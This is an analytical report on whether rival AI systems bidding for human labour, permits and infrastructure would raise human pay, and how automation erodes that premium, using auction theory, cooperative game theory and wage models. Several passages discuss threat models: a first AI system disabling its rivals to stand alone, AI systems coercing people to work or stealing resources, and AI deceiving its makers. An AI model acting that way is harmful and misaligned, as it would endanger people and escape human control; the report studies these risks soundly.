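# Whether rival AI systems would bid up the price of human cooperation, and for how long

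## What rival AI systems might need from people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machines that people build, power and repair, on land that people own. At present companies pay for all of this. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers now ask what would change if AI systems paid for it themselves, each pursuing its own goals but still depending on human work or permission. One hopeful answer is that people might do well if several AI systems had to compete for their help, because a seller with two eager buyers usually gets a better price than a seller with one. But this might not last, because the same systems might find ways to manage without people.

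### The assumed situation

The scenario contains several AI systems, none of which controls the others. This makes it multipolar, which *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines as a world where no single agent takes over. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, infers an AI system's preferences from what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. The bidding argument requires only preferences in this sense.

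The scenario also gives each system money to spend and the ability to make agreements, which is its largest departure from present law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) examines a form of legal personhood under which AI systems could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that each AI system have a right to own the compute (computing capacity) it runs on and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These remain proposals, and today's bidders are companies run by people. A developer hires the electricians, applies for the permits and signs the power contract, and any gain goes to its owners.

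It is uncertain whether several powerful systems would coexist. *Against Coercion* assumes that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more able than any person, will arrive as many distinct systems in different jurisdictions. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first system strong enough to disable its rivals has a motive to do so. It ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than the next system needs to catch up and prepare a defence. In one of their examples, an attack takes 30 units of time on average, the rival lags by 15 and a defence takes 3, so the rival is usually ready at 18 and the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single survivor is almost certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer several systems, but they argue provisionally that attacks will probably be quicker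 to prepare than defences and that the lag will probably be long. In their model, either condition is enough to leave only one system.

### Labour, consent and infrastructure access

AI systems might pay people for three kinds of things, which can be called human inputs. The most familiar is labour. A substation is a fenced yard of transformers and switches that lowers the voltage of power for local use. If a part fails there, the data centre it feeds may lose its supply, and somebody has to travel to the site, make the equipment safe and fit a new part. An AI system might diagnose the fault from sensor readings within seconds but still be unable to make the repair itself.

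Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes that this dependence would end when an AI population, with its chips, robots and power supply, could survive and grow indefinitely with no people alive. She thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. She adds that if people were still doing the physical upkeep of power plants at that point, AI systems might struggle to maintain the grid they rely on.

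In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, differ by decades. Cotra holds to better-than-even odds that AI will stop needing people within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median is fifty. Much of their dispute is about robot bodies. Lee points out that human hands have fine touch and that a robot which needs a factory repair every week does not pay for itself. He expects machines to do 99 per cent of many jobs while a person stays nearby to do the rest, for example at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. He also suspects that much of what keeps a chip factory running is know-how that its technicians have never written down. Cotra thinks that weak robot "brains" are a bigger obstacle than weak robot bodies, and that companies will train AI systems on the unwritten know-how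 because it would be profitable. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going, and Lee does not dispute it. The number of people needed matters for bargaining as well as the date, because an AI system could recruit or coerce a thousand people far more easily than ten million.

Consent means permission that a person or community has the legal or practical power to refuse, such as a town's permit for a data centre. The residents may do no work on the building; they only agree not to block it. Engineering skill can't replace the permit, but the permit has value only if building without it would go badly for the builder. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that wants zinc and can buy it or steal it. Stealing is cheaper unless the owners punish theft, for instance with fines, limits on electricity and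 compute, or loss of internet access. The owners will punish theft only if doing so costs them less than tolerating the loss. By the same reasoning, an AI system has reason to pay for a town's agreement only if the town, or a government behind it, could and would enforce a refusal.

Infrastructure access is the use of land, power, networks, chips or machines that people own or run. An AI system could build its own power plant, but that would take land, fuel, equipment and time, and a utility with a spare grid connection can save it the wait. Cotra describes TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as the bottleneck even for companies that design their own chips. Owners of infrastructure can earn from it without working, so a robot that replaces a power line's repair crew does not replace the line's owner. A machine cannot substitute for a town's permit, though a permit from a neighboring town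 might.

### What a buyer will pay

What an AI system would offer for any of these inputs depends on the input's marginal value, which is the worth of one more unit given what the buyer already has. A family with no boiler in January would pay a lot for one, but almost nothing for a second. This is how something vital can have a low price. The first crew able to restore a dead substation may save an AI system weeks of lost computing, while a fifth crew adds very little. AI systems could therefore find people indispensable as a group and still place little value on each additional person.

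A seller's reservation price is the lowest payment they will accept. An electrician with plenty of other work will want more than one with rent due on Friday. A town's reservation price is whatever payment would make residents willing to live beside the noise and the pylons, though some residents may not accept any amount.

The remaining quantity is replacement cost, which is what a buyer would have to spend to get the same result without the person. A householder who can mend a dripping tap with a cheap washer and a free hour will not pay a plumber much, however annoying the drip. An AI system might similarly use a repair robot, or a spare transformer that makes an urgent repair unnecessary. A buyer will therefore offer no more than the value of the input or the cost of doing without the person, whichever is smaller.

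### Rivals who outbid each other

The standard picture of rivals competing on price alone is Bertrand competition, in which each betters the other's offer until one of them gains nothing by going further. It is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who in 1883 reviewed a book in which Antoine Augustin Cournot had imagined two owners of mineral springs with identical water. Bertrand objected that if either owner cut his price he would draw nearly all the buyers, the other would then cut further, and the price would fall without limit. *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) shows that Bertrand did not draw the conclusion now in textbooks. He thought the owners would do best to set a common price. The economist Irving Fisher suggested in 1898 that each would undersell the other as long as any profit remained, which brings the price down to cost.

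Rival AI systems can bid up the price of a person's work. Suppose that two systems each need a substation back in service today, and only one electrician within reach can do the job. A single system would offer the least she would accept, or a little more, and she would take it. With two, the system she turns down goes without the repair, so each has reason to outbid the other. The bidding stops when the price reaches what the repair is worth to one of them, or what a substitute would cost it. The competition premium is the difference between what she earns with rival buyers and what a single buyer would have paid, and two bidders are enough to produce it.

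The result depends on conditions that may not hold, including that the people whose help the AI systems need are scarce. Mohseni shows that if AI systems can get the same input from any of several identical groups of people, those groups underbid one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI systems need the input. The bidders' capacity matters too. Francis Edgeworth found in 1897 that the price may never settle if two competing sellers together cannot supply all the buyers. Wages may be unstable in the same way if two AI systems together cannot use every available worker, because the system that loses the bidding can still hire the people its rival left, at a lower wage.

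Collusion is a more serious threat to the premium. Bertrand expected the spring owners to collude, and two AI systems would likewise do better to agree on a low offer and share the work. According to Magnan de Bornier, Cournot thought such an agreement would not hold without a formal contract, since each owner could profit briefly by breaking it. But the AI systems in this scenario can make agreements. If they can commit to paying an electrician, they may also be able to agree not to outbid each other for her.

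### Why several AI systems might be safer than one

The question of price is part of a larger argument about how many powerful AI systems would be best for the world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 90 per cent chance that it does not share those values, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that even if most systems are unfriendly, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

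The arithmetic holds only if each system's values are independent of the others'. Systems that developers train in similar ways on similar data might all go wrong together, and then having several offers little more protection than having one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worry that several systems might fight long wars that kill human bystanders. Their preference for several systems is tentative and depends on such wars being rare. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues against a single dominant organisation because its failure could bring everything down, the chance to control it could attract ruthless people, and there could be too little testing to catch an AI system that deceives its makers.

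One possible reason why having several AI systems might help people is that it gives them bargaining power, even if no system pays them. In Thompson's model of rival superintelligences, each system is too strong for a government to punish and takes from the people within its reach. Those people can move their production to a rival's territory, unless the systems collude or one becomes dominant. A patient system takes less in order to keep them, but under Thompson's payoffs it would take the same amount without rivals, because people who lose everything produce little for it to take later. Rivals make a difference when the local system is impatient, because people can then flee and lose less from then on.

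*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is more pessimistic about any such bargain. It accepts that people and AI systems could reach a mutually beneficial agreement, but argues that negotiation depends on a balance of power. It considers an invasive species a closer analogy for AI systems, since developers design them to do what people do. If that is right, the number of AI systems matters less than whether any of them still needs what people have.

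### The claim and its two halves

This report tests the claim that competition between AI systems raises what people earn for their cooperation only as long as people are hard to replace. The closest published version of this claim is in Mohseni's paper, where rivalry between AI systems increases the human share of resources, but never beyond the fraction of output that an AI system would lose without people. That fraction falls to zero as AI systems stop depending on people.

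The claim contains two predictions that need separate answers. The first is that the competition premium vanishes, so that people earn no more from many AI buyers than they would from one. The second is that the price itself vanishes, so that labour, consent and infrastructure access earn nothing. If only one AI system wanted to build in a town, the town would lose the premium but could still charge for its permit. Wages might behave similarly. In the chapter that *Superintelligence 17* summarises, Bostrom expects human labour to earn about as much as its machine substitutes cost, which might be too little to live on but would still be more than zero.

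## How bidding between rivals sets the price

A simple example shows where the bidding for a person's work would stop. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each have a dead substation, and the only electrician within reach has time to repair just one today. Restoring power is worth 100 to A and 80 to B. The electrician will not do the job for less than 10. Either system could also get the repair without paying her, for instance by flying in a robot or, if nobody would punish it, by forcing her to work.

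### One electrician and two bidders

In the first case, a robot costs 150, more than the repair is worth to either system, so A would pay the electrician up to 100 and B up to 80. Bidding rises to 80, where B drops out. A has to offer only slightly more, so the electrician earns about 80 for a repair worth 100 to A.

A bidder's willingness to pay is the most it would offer, given the repair's value and the replacement cost. The price then follows:

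*price = the second-highest willingness to pay, or the reservation price if that is larger*

There is no deal if even the top bidder would not pay the reservation price. If the top bidder would pay it but the second bidder would not, the reservation price sets the wage. For example, if the repair were worth only 6 to B, B could not make an offer the electrician would accept, and A would pay her 10, the same as if B did not exist.

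Now suppose the cost of a robot falls to 30. The repairs are as valuable as before, but neither system will pay the electrician more than 30 when a robot would do the job for that, so she earns 30. If the cost falls to 5, neither will offer her more than 5, and she stays at home.

If A had no rival, it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 10, and the electrician would accept it whether a robot cost 150 or 30. The competition premium is therefore 70 when a robot costs 150, 20 when it costs 30, and zero when it costs 5.

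| Cost of a robot | Most A would pay | Most B would pay | Price with both bidding | Price with A alone | Competition premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | no deal | no deal | 0 |

Rivalry therefore continues to raise the electrician's pay after a machine can do her job. A robot that costs 90 doesn't affect her pay, because B would have stopped bidding at 80 anyway. Below 80, every further cut in the robot's cost lowers her pay by the same amount, until the robot costs as little as her reservation price and the premium is gone. Her wages depend heavily on when a robot can repair a substation for less than her reservation price, and perhaps little on when it can first do the repair at all.

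In this example the premium and the job end at almost the same point because the electrician's reservation price stays at 10. That price might fall. If cheap robots have already taken most of her other customers, she may be willing to work for 3. If a robot then costs 5, two rival systems would bid her pay up to 5, while a single system would pay her 3. She would still have work and a small premium, but she would be much worse off than when a robot cost 150.

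The two systems may also have different substitutes for the electrician. Suppose that B owns a robot that can do the job for 20, while A would have to spend 150. B will not bid above 20, so A hires her for 20. If A owns the robot instead, B hires her for 20. One bidder with a cheap substitute is enough to cut her pay from 80 to 20, because a higher price depends on having two bidders who both lack one. If a third system, C, also has a dead substation, values the repair at 70 and has no robot, the price rises to 70.

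### What the losing bidder contributes

The electrician should accept no less than 80 from A, and she might get more. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of outcomes from which no group of participants could do better by breaking away. Modica's *Class notes on Cooperative Games* works out the core for one seller and two buyers who value the good at different amounts, and finds that the price can lie anywhere between the two valuations. If A tried to pay 70, the electrician and B could agree on 75 and both would gain. Once A offers 80, she can't get a better deal from B, because B won't pay more than 80. Whether A ends up paying 80 or 95 depends on how well A and the electrician bargain, and on whether A believes that she would really turn down 85. If both systems can replace her with a robot for 30, there is no room for bargaining, because neither will pay more than 30 and competition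 between them keeps the price from falling below it.

The single buyer's price of 10 is uncertain because it assumes that A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and A would lose 90 by walking away, much more than the electrician would. In Modica's two-person example any division of the gain is in the core, and an equal split would pay the electrician 55 when a robot costs 150 and 20 when it costs 30. A second bidder would then add only 25 or 10 to the electrician's pay, compared with 70 or 20 in the table. A second AI system therefore helps people less if they could already bargain well with one, and it helps people with no savings and no other work the most.

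The losing bidder earns nothing, but its presence can affect the price. *The Assignment Game I*, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, shows this with an imaginary horse market devised by the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. Eight people each own a horse, and ten others each want one. The sellers' valuations run from $10 to $26 and the buyers' from $15 to $30. Five horses are sold, at a price between $21 and $21.50. The lower limit is set by the buyer with the sixth-highest valuation, who values a horse at $21 and doesn't get one. Without him, the limit would be $20.

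B is in the position of that sixth buyer, so the electrician could easily lose her premium. If B stops bidding, A saves up to 70 and B loses nothing, so even a small payment from A would give B a reason to stop. The electrician would lose as much as A would save, so in principle she could pay B to keep bidding. But she would first have to find out about the arrangement, and she would need the money. Shapley and Shubik point out that rules against collusion, or the cost of arranging it, may prevent such payments.

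Shapley and Shubik also point out that the buyers with the most to gain are in a weak bargaining position, because they cannot credibly threaten to go without. If horse dealers know that a man is desperate for a horse, they may combine against him. An AI system about to lose weeks of computing would have the same problem if the electrician knew about the impending loss. The system would therefore benefit from keeping the value of the repair secret. The bidding formula leaves this out because it takes the values as given.

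### Many people and many jobs

The electrician did well partly because she was the only one available. Suppose instead that three AI systems each need one repair crew and that no robot can do the job. A crew is worth 80 to each system, and every crew will work for as little as 10.

If there are two crews, one system will go without. The system about to lose out has reason to offer a little more, up to 80, so the price rises to 80. If there are four crews, one will be idle, so it offers to work for less than the others. Another crew then has to do the same, and the price falls to 10. With exactly three crews, nobody is left out on either side, and any price between 10 and 80 is possible. A robot that costs 30 would lower the price to 30 if there are two crews, but make no difference if there are four, because they already earn 10.

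Shapley and Shubik proved that in any market where each participant buys or sells one indivisible item, the outcomes in the core are exactly those that result from prices at which supply equals demand.

The restriction to one item each matters because an AI system would probably want many workers. Suppose that two systems have 500 jobs each and that there are 999 crews. The price would not reach 80, even though there is one more job than there are crews, because of Edgeworth's difficulty. The outbid system can still hire the 499 crews left over for 10 each and gain 499 times 70, or 34,930, while matching a price of 80 would leave it with nothing. With 500 crews or fewer, the outbid system gets nobody, and the price does go to 80. So when there are only a few large buyers, the price goes that high only if people are scarce enough that one buyer could employ all of them.

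### The glove market

Game theorists study the contrast between two crews and four with a model called the glove market. *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games* (Apartsin and Holzman, 2003) defines it as a market in which people own several goods that are useful only in equal amounts. In the classroom version, each person owns a left glove or a right glove, and a pair is worth 1 but a single glove is worth nothing. The model also fits production in fixed proportions, such as a repair that takes one crew and one site.

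One person owns a left glove, two others each own a right glove, and only a pair has any value. The owner of the left glove gets the entire value of the pair. If she agreed to leave 20% of it to one right-glove owner, the other would offer to accept 10%, and the two would keep undercutting each other until their share fell to zero. The right-glove owners are an extreme case of people who are indispensable as a group and still earn nothing.

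A tiny change in the number of traders can reverse which side gains. In Modica's example, a market has one more right glove than left gloves, and the owners of right gloves get nothing. If two left gloves are added, the owners of left gloves get nothing instead. Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt (2005), in *The Asympotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game*, describe a million sellers facing a million and one buyers. Each seller gets the full value of the good, but if two more sellers arrive, the price drops to zero. They call that prediction preposterous for a market of such a size, which seems right, since nobody in the market could know which side was larger.

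Another objection, which Apartsin and Holzman take from the mathematician Michael Maschler, is that a good can be oversupplied even when each of its owners is needed. In his example, two people own two left gloves each and three people own one right glove each. Because there are four left gloves and only three right ones, the owners of left gloves get nothing in the core. But if either of them withdrew, the others could make only two pairs instead of three.

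In this case there are three systems and four crews, and the crews are organised into two unions of two. Each job creates a gain of 70, for a total of 210 across the three jobs. Either union can turn the surplus of crews into a shortage by refusing to work. Maschler preferred a solution called the bargaining set, which contains every division in which any threat to leave for a better deal can be met with a counter-threat. In this example, it allows the unions anything from nothing to the entire 210, so it does not settle what they would get.

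The unions' advantage depends on organisation. Apartsin and Holzman show that when everybody owns one glove, the bargaining set is the same as the core, and the side with more gloves gets nothing. They also constructed a market in which six people each own one unit of two different goods. Both goods are oversupplied, and any one of the six could leave without reducing the total value. But the bargaining set still includes an outcome where the six take everything, because they have partners who can help them answer a threat. A landowner who controls both a site and its grid connection might have some of the same flexibility.

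### Sharing by average contribution

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed, divides the gain without sudden jumps. If participants arrive one at a time, each one's Shapley value is the average amount their arrival adds to the total, taken over every possible order. With one left glove and two right ones, the owner of the left glove adds nothing if she comes first and completes a pair if she comes second or third, so she gets two thirds of the gain. The owners of the right gloves get one sixth each.

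Liggett and colleagues give a formula for markets of any size. With three buyers who each want one item, a seller's share of the gain from a trade is 0.65 if there are two sellers, 0.5 if there are three and about 0.27 if there are four. The gain from one repair is 70, so the seller's share of it is 45.5, 35 or about 19.

| Number of crews | Wage under bidding | Gain per crew under bidding | Gain per crew by Shapley value |
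|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 10 to 80 | 0 to 70 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 19 |

A fourth crew considerably reduces what the others get under either method, but under the Shapley value they still get something. Every crew gets the 19 in the last row, including the one with no work.

That feature is also why open bidding would not produce these shares. Modica observes that the owner of the left glove could offer one of the other owners a private deal that gives each of them one twelfth more than the Shapley value and leaves the remaining owner with nothing. To prevent this, the owners of the right gloves would have to refuse such deals. Modica suggests that each might be persuaded to refuse by reasoning that, if the offer had gone to the other, he would have wanted the other to turn it down. Among crews, a union or a law might have the same effect. Liggett and colleagues note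 that economists have also designed bargaining procedures that lead selfish participants to the Shapley value without any appeal to fairness. Those procedures have their own rules about who meets whom and who makes offers, though, and rival AI systems might have no reason to follow them.

In a very large market the protection is weaker still. Liggett and colleagues credit Shapley and Shubik with showing that if there are, say, 10 per cent more sellers than buyers, the sellers' Shapley value falls to zero as the market grows, exactly as in the core. If the sellers outnumber the buyers by a fixed number, the value approaches one half. Liggett and colleagues found that it settles between zero and one half when the excess is about the square root of the number of participants. In a market of a million people with 1,000 more sellers than buyers, their formula gives each seller about 17 per cent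 of the gain from a trade. With 100,000 more sellers, the share is less than 0.01 per cent.

The Shapley value therefore avoids the absurd result in which one extra worker wipes out the gains of a million others, but it does little for workers when there are far more of them than needed. If AI systems needed ten million people and twenty million were willing to work, both methods would leave wages close to the reservation price. Organising helps here too. Liggett and colleagues show that when supply exceeds demand, sellers who each control more units receive more per unit, though never more than half of the unit's value.

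### Outside offers in real labour markets

Economists have used the same kind of bidding to explain wages when companies compete for workers. Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin published the best-known model in 2002, called a sequential auction because offers reach the worker one after another. *Labour Market Dynamics with Sequential Auctions*, a preliminary draft by Robin (2009), sets out a simple form of it. An unemployed person who meets an employer has no other offer, so the employer pays the reservation wage and keeps the whole gain. If the worker later meets a second employer, the two bid against each other. Robin assumes that every job is equally productive, so neither employer has a reason to stop until the worker has the entire gain. If the jobs differed, the bidding would stop at the loser's limit, as it did with A and B.

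In the model, the electrician usually has to wait for a rival employer instead of facing A and B on the same morning, which makes competition look less generous. Robin estimates from American data that people with jobs meet new employers at only about 14 per cent of the rate that unemployed people do. In his data, an unemployed person's chance of finding work in a given month ranges roughly from 20 to 45 per cent. At 30 per cent, someone with a job would meet a rival employer in about 4 per cent of months and wait two years on average. Robin also puts the monthly rate of layoffs at 1.5 per cent, so about one worker in four would lose the job before any rival appeared.

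Another effect in Robin's model reduces the premium. If people's income while unemployed stays the same, they accept a lower starting wage in a more productive economy, because they expect employers to bid for them later. An AI system that hired people where rivals were sure to follow could also pay less at first, so the workers would in effect pay in advance for part of their later gain.

French data suggest that this kind of competition raises pay. *Wage Bargaining with On-the-Job Search* (Cahuc, Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2006) uses records that link workers to their employers to estimate how much workers gain from rival offers and how much from their own bargaining power. It finds no significant bargaining power among workers with low or intermediate skills, and a modest amount among highly skilled workers. For most people, then, pay rose above the reservation wage mainly because another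 employer wanted them. If the same held for AI employers, most workers' pay would depend heavily on the number of bidders. The estimates assume that employers know about rival offers and respond to them.

Roussille and Scuderi (2026), in *Bidding for Talent*, tested a closely related assumption on Hired.com, an American recruitment website where companies apply to technology workers. Candidates post a profile with the salary they would like, and interested companies send interview requests that include the salary they expect to pay. Roussille and Scuderi could therefore see every offer a candidate received on the site, including those she turned down. In San Francisco, the market they analysed, 2,121 companies made 267,940 offers to 44,321 people. The typical candidate on the site was a software engineer with about eleven years of experience who was asking for $139,000.

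Companies offered exactly the requested salary 77 per cent of the time, less 15 per cent and more only 8 per cent, which did not look like the result of an auction. Only 2.6 per cent of jobs carried the same offer to every candidate, so companies were tailoring their offers to what people asked for rather than paying a fixed rate for each job.

Roussille and Scuderi then looked at what happened when competition for workers changed. New profiles appear on the site in batches and stay visible for two weeks, so the number of candidates per company varies for reasons that have little to do with the wider economy. Under the bidding model, offers should be higher when there are fewer candidates. On Hired.com, candidates received more offers at those times, but the offers were no higher relative to the salaries they had requested, and the requested salaries did not change either.

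A more formal test gave the same result. Roussille and Scuderi estimated how strongly pay affected candidates' decisions and compared five accounts of how companies set pay. The accounts differed in whether companies considered how their own offers changed a candidate's options, and whether they used a candidate's profile to predict how much that person would like to work for them. Under each account, a company's offer implies how much the candidate was worth to it. A two-week shortage of candidates should not change that figure, because it does not make anyone a better engineer. In the account that came closest to passing this test, companies know that a low offer puts some people off, but they ignore their rivals' strategies and do not tailor pay to individual tastes. This account also did best on the final salaries of the people hired, most of which were close to the first offer.

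Workers still earned less than they were worth to these companies. In the favoured account the average gap is 19.5 per cent, or $31,640. Because jobs differ in more than pay, an employer can pay somewhat less than a rival and still hire people. A typical candidate would give up about 12 per cent of her requested salary to work for a company that was noticeably more attractive (one standard deviation better) in other respects. If a 1 per cent rise in pay makes people about 4 per cent more likely to accept, which is close to what Roussille and Scuderi estimated, the most profitable wage is four fifths of what the worker is worth. The electrician's price of 80 assumed that she did not care whom she worked for. If she trusted A more than B, A could hire her for less than B's best offer.

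These results weaken the case for the bidding formula but do not refute it. The test covers short-term changes in the number of candidates on one website, where companies make offers based on profiles and candidates can also look for work elsewhere. Candidates may have considered the strength of the whole market when they chose what salary to ask for, in which case competition had already affected the salaries. Roussille and Scuderi do not test what happens when a worker takes one company's offer to another and asks it to do better, which is the step that raises the price in the sequential auction. An electrician who wanted 80 from A would have to do that, and she would need a way to prove that B's offer was real.

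The result also depends on how much effort human recruiters put into tailoring their offers. The profiles on Hired.com contain enough information to predict, imperfectly, whether a candidate prefers large, established companies or start-ups. Roussille and Scuderi found that companies did not use this information to offer less to the candidates who would like them most, although doing so would have been profitable. In their model, companies that did so would make more offers, and workers would keep a smaller share of the gain. An AI system that could easily estimate each person's preferences and reservation price might behave more like those companies. Two such systems would still have to outbid each other for the electrician, but each would know how little it could offer someone its rival did not want.

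## The view that the premium ends when people can be replaced

In the bidding example, the electrician's pay fell with the cost of a robot once the robot was cheap enough to compete, but the example didn't explain what determines that cost. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works this out for an economy where AI can do every kind of work. He concludes that a person's pay would settle at the value of the computing that the person saves. Anything people had earned above that level because no machine could yet do their work would disappear.

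### Work that people or compute can do

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. Either people or computers can supply each kind:

*work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed per unit of work)*

One unit of labour does one unit of work. If a computer system needs four units of compute for one repair, eight units can replace two people. If no amount of compute would be enough for some kind of work, the compute needed is treated as infinite. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the know-how that makes the compute needed finite for every kind of work. AI could then do all work in principle, though some of it might cost too much to be worthwhile.

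The definition covers physical work by counting the energy machines use along with their computing. It also covers work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows the patient thoroughly and never tires, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. He therefore gives such work a high but finite compute requirement.

He also assumes that total compute grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so workers and compute each earn what their last unit adds to output.

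Work is a *bottleneck* if output cannot grow forever unless the quantity of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. Work is *supplementary* if output can keep growing while both the quantity and the price of that work stay within bounds. He suggests that hospitality, design, literature and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

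In the long run, compute does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Suppose AI systems diagnosed faults and left every repair to people. As compute grew, diagnoses would multiply while the number of repairs stayed the same. Each additional diagnosis would be worth less and each additional repair more, until it was worth using compute for repairs too. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. Restrepo replies that the principle does not require both partners to specialise. When one is much larger, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative price.

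### Why the wage stops rising with output

Suppose, for example, that a small economy needs only diagnoses and repairs, and that its output is the square root of the product of the number of diagnoses and the number of repairs. It has 100 workers, who can each do one diagnosis or one repair. With no computers, 50 people do each job, output is 50 and each worker earns 0.5.

Now suppose that AI can do both jobs, with one unit of compute for a diagnosis and four for a repair. Workers should then do repairs, since each of them saves four units of compute that way and only one by diagnosing. The 100 workers free 400 units between them, so the economy produces exactly what it would produce with no workers and 400 more units of compute. The best plan is to spend half of this total on each job, which yields one unit of output for every four units of compute:

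*output = ¼ × (compute + 400)*

This holds once the economy has at least 400 units of compute. Restrepo proves that any economy that meets his assumptions ends up with a formula of this kind when all work is a bottleneck:

*output = A × (compute + the compute that all workers together save)*

*A* is the output from one more unit of compute. Employing a worker saves the compute needed to copy the most demanding work that people with the same skill can do, which Restrepo calls the skill's compute-equivalent. The wage is *A* multiplied by that amount of compute, or ¼ × 4 = 1 in the example.

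While only people can do repairs, people and compute make each other more valuable, because every extra diagnosis makes a repair worth more. Once AI can do repairs too, the contributions of people and compute add together, so more compute still raises output but no longer raises the value of a worker.

This ceiling also applies to wages for supplementary work. If the people doing it cost more than the compute needed to replace them, replacing them would save money. People keep doing some of this work because so many are available for it that their wages are too low to justify using compute. These jobs may last, but Restrepo's model gives no reason to expect their pay to keep rising.

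### Gradual and sudden losses

Restrepo considers two extreme paths to this state. On one, AI could do every job from the start, but there is too little compute to use it everywhere. In the example, the first 400 units of compute are worth more in diagnosis than in repairs. As they arrive, workers move into repairs, and the wage eventually rises from 0.5 to 1. Compute starts to take on repairs only when a worker costs as much as the compute that would replace her, so the wage stays at 1 and nobody suffers a sudden loss. More generally, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly along this path, although pay for a particular skill can fall for a while as AI takes over its easier tasks.

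On the path where algorithms are the limit, there is plenty of compute but nobody knows how to make it do repairs. Suppose compute reaches 10,000 units before anyone solves the problem. The economy then has 10,000 diagnoses but only 100 repairs. Output is 1,000 and the wage is 5. When a repair system arrives, the wage drops at once to 1, while output jumps to 2,600. Each worker loses 4, which is the scarcity premium, the part of the wage above replacement cost. Restrepo shows that a drop like this must come when AI masters the last task of a skill, because workers with that skill have no other task that uses it to move to.

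| Compute | Can AI do repairs? | Output | Wage | Share of output paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 400 | yes | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | no | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | yes | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | yes | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

Restrepo does not consider a single buyer, but the example can be extended to include one. If one AI system owned all the compute and could make take-it-or-leave-it offers, it would need to pay workers only slightly more than the 0.5 each could earn working for themselves. The competition premium therefore falls from 4.5 just before AI learns to do repairs to 0.5 afterwards, a loss of almost nine tenths.

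Workers' collective power falls much further. Before the repair system exists, a general strike would cut output to zero. With a million units of compute and a repair system, a strike would cut output only from 250,100 to 250,000. Restrepo's title refers to this loss of power. He observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that we would not be missed in a world with AGI.

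### How much the saved compute might be worth

The wage depends on how much compute it takes to copy a person, which nobody knows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and elsewhere uses a range that starts at 10¹⁵. Suppose an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a different rent would change every result in proportion.

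| Operations a second to match a brain | Chips needed | Hourly cost at $2 a chip | Hourly cost at $0.20 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2 | $0.20 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $20 | $2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $2,000 | $200 |

The typical engineer on Hired.com was asking for about $70 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. If replicating her took 10¹⁶ operations a second, competition from AI would cut her pay to $20 an hour. If it took 10¹⁸, renting the chips would cost far more than hiring her, even at a tenth of the assumed price, and AI would not affect her pay. This range is too wide to show whether the wage floor is comfortable or far below what people can live on.

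Even an exact figure for the brain's computation would not be enough to work out the cost of replacing a worker, because an AI system might do the same work with far fewer operations, or need far more. An electrician's replacement would also need a body. The price of a chip depends on what else people or AI systems could do with it. If rival AI systems bid up the price of chips, they also raise the cost of replacing people, which could support wages even when the systems don't compete for workers directly.

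### Total wages, land and energy

In Restrepo's model, total wages can never fall below what they were in an economy without any compute, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose that a small group of workers left the economy to live exactly as people did before. They would produce what such a group used to earn. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so the group's departure could not raise the combined output of the group and everyone else. The group must therefore be earning at least that much before it leaves.

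This guarantee covers only the sum of all wages, so workers with one skill could lose while others gained more. It also holds only relative to a world without compute. In the example, workers earn 1 after AI learns to do repairs, which is twice what they earned without compute but a fifth of what they earned the day before.

The guarantee fails if production also needs something in limited supply, such as land or energy. The group that left would need fields and electricity, and the AI economy might outbid it for both. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources too. But a tenant with no land could earn less and pay more rent. If AI systems could own property, as this scenario allows,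 they might collect some of that rent. Scarce land would also weaken people's position against a single AI buyer, because working for themselves would be worth less.

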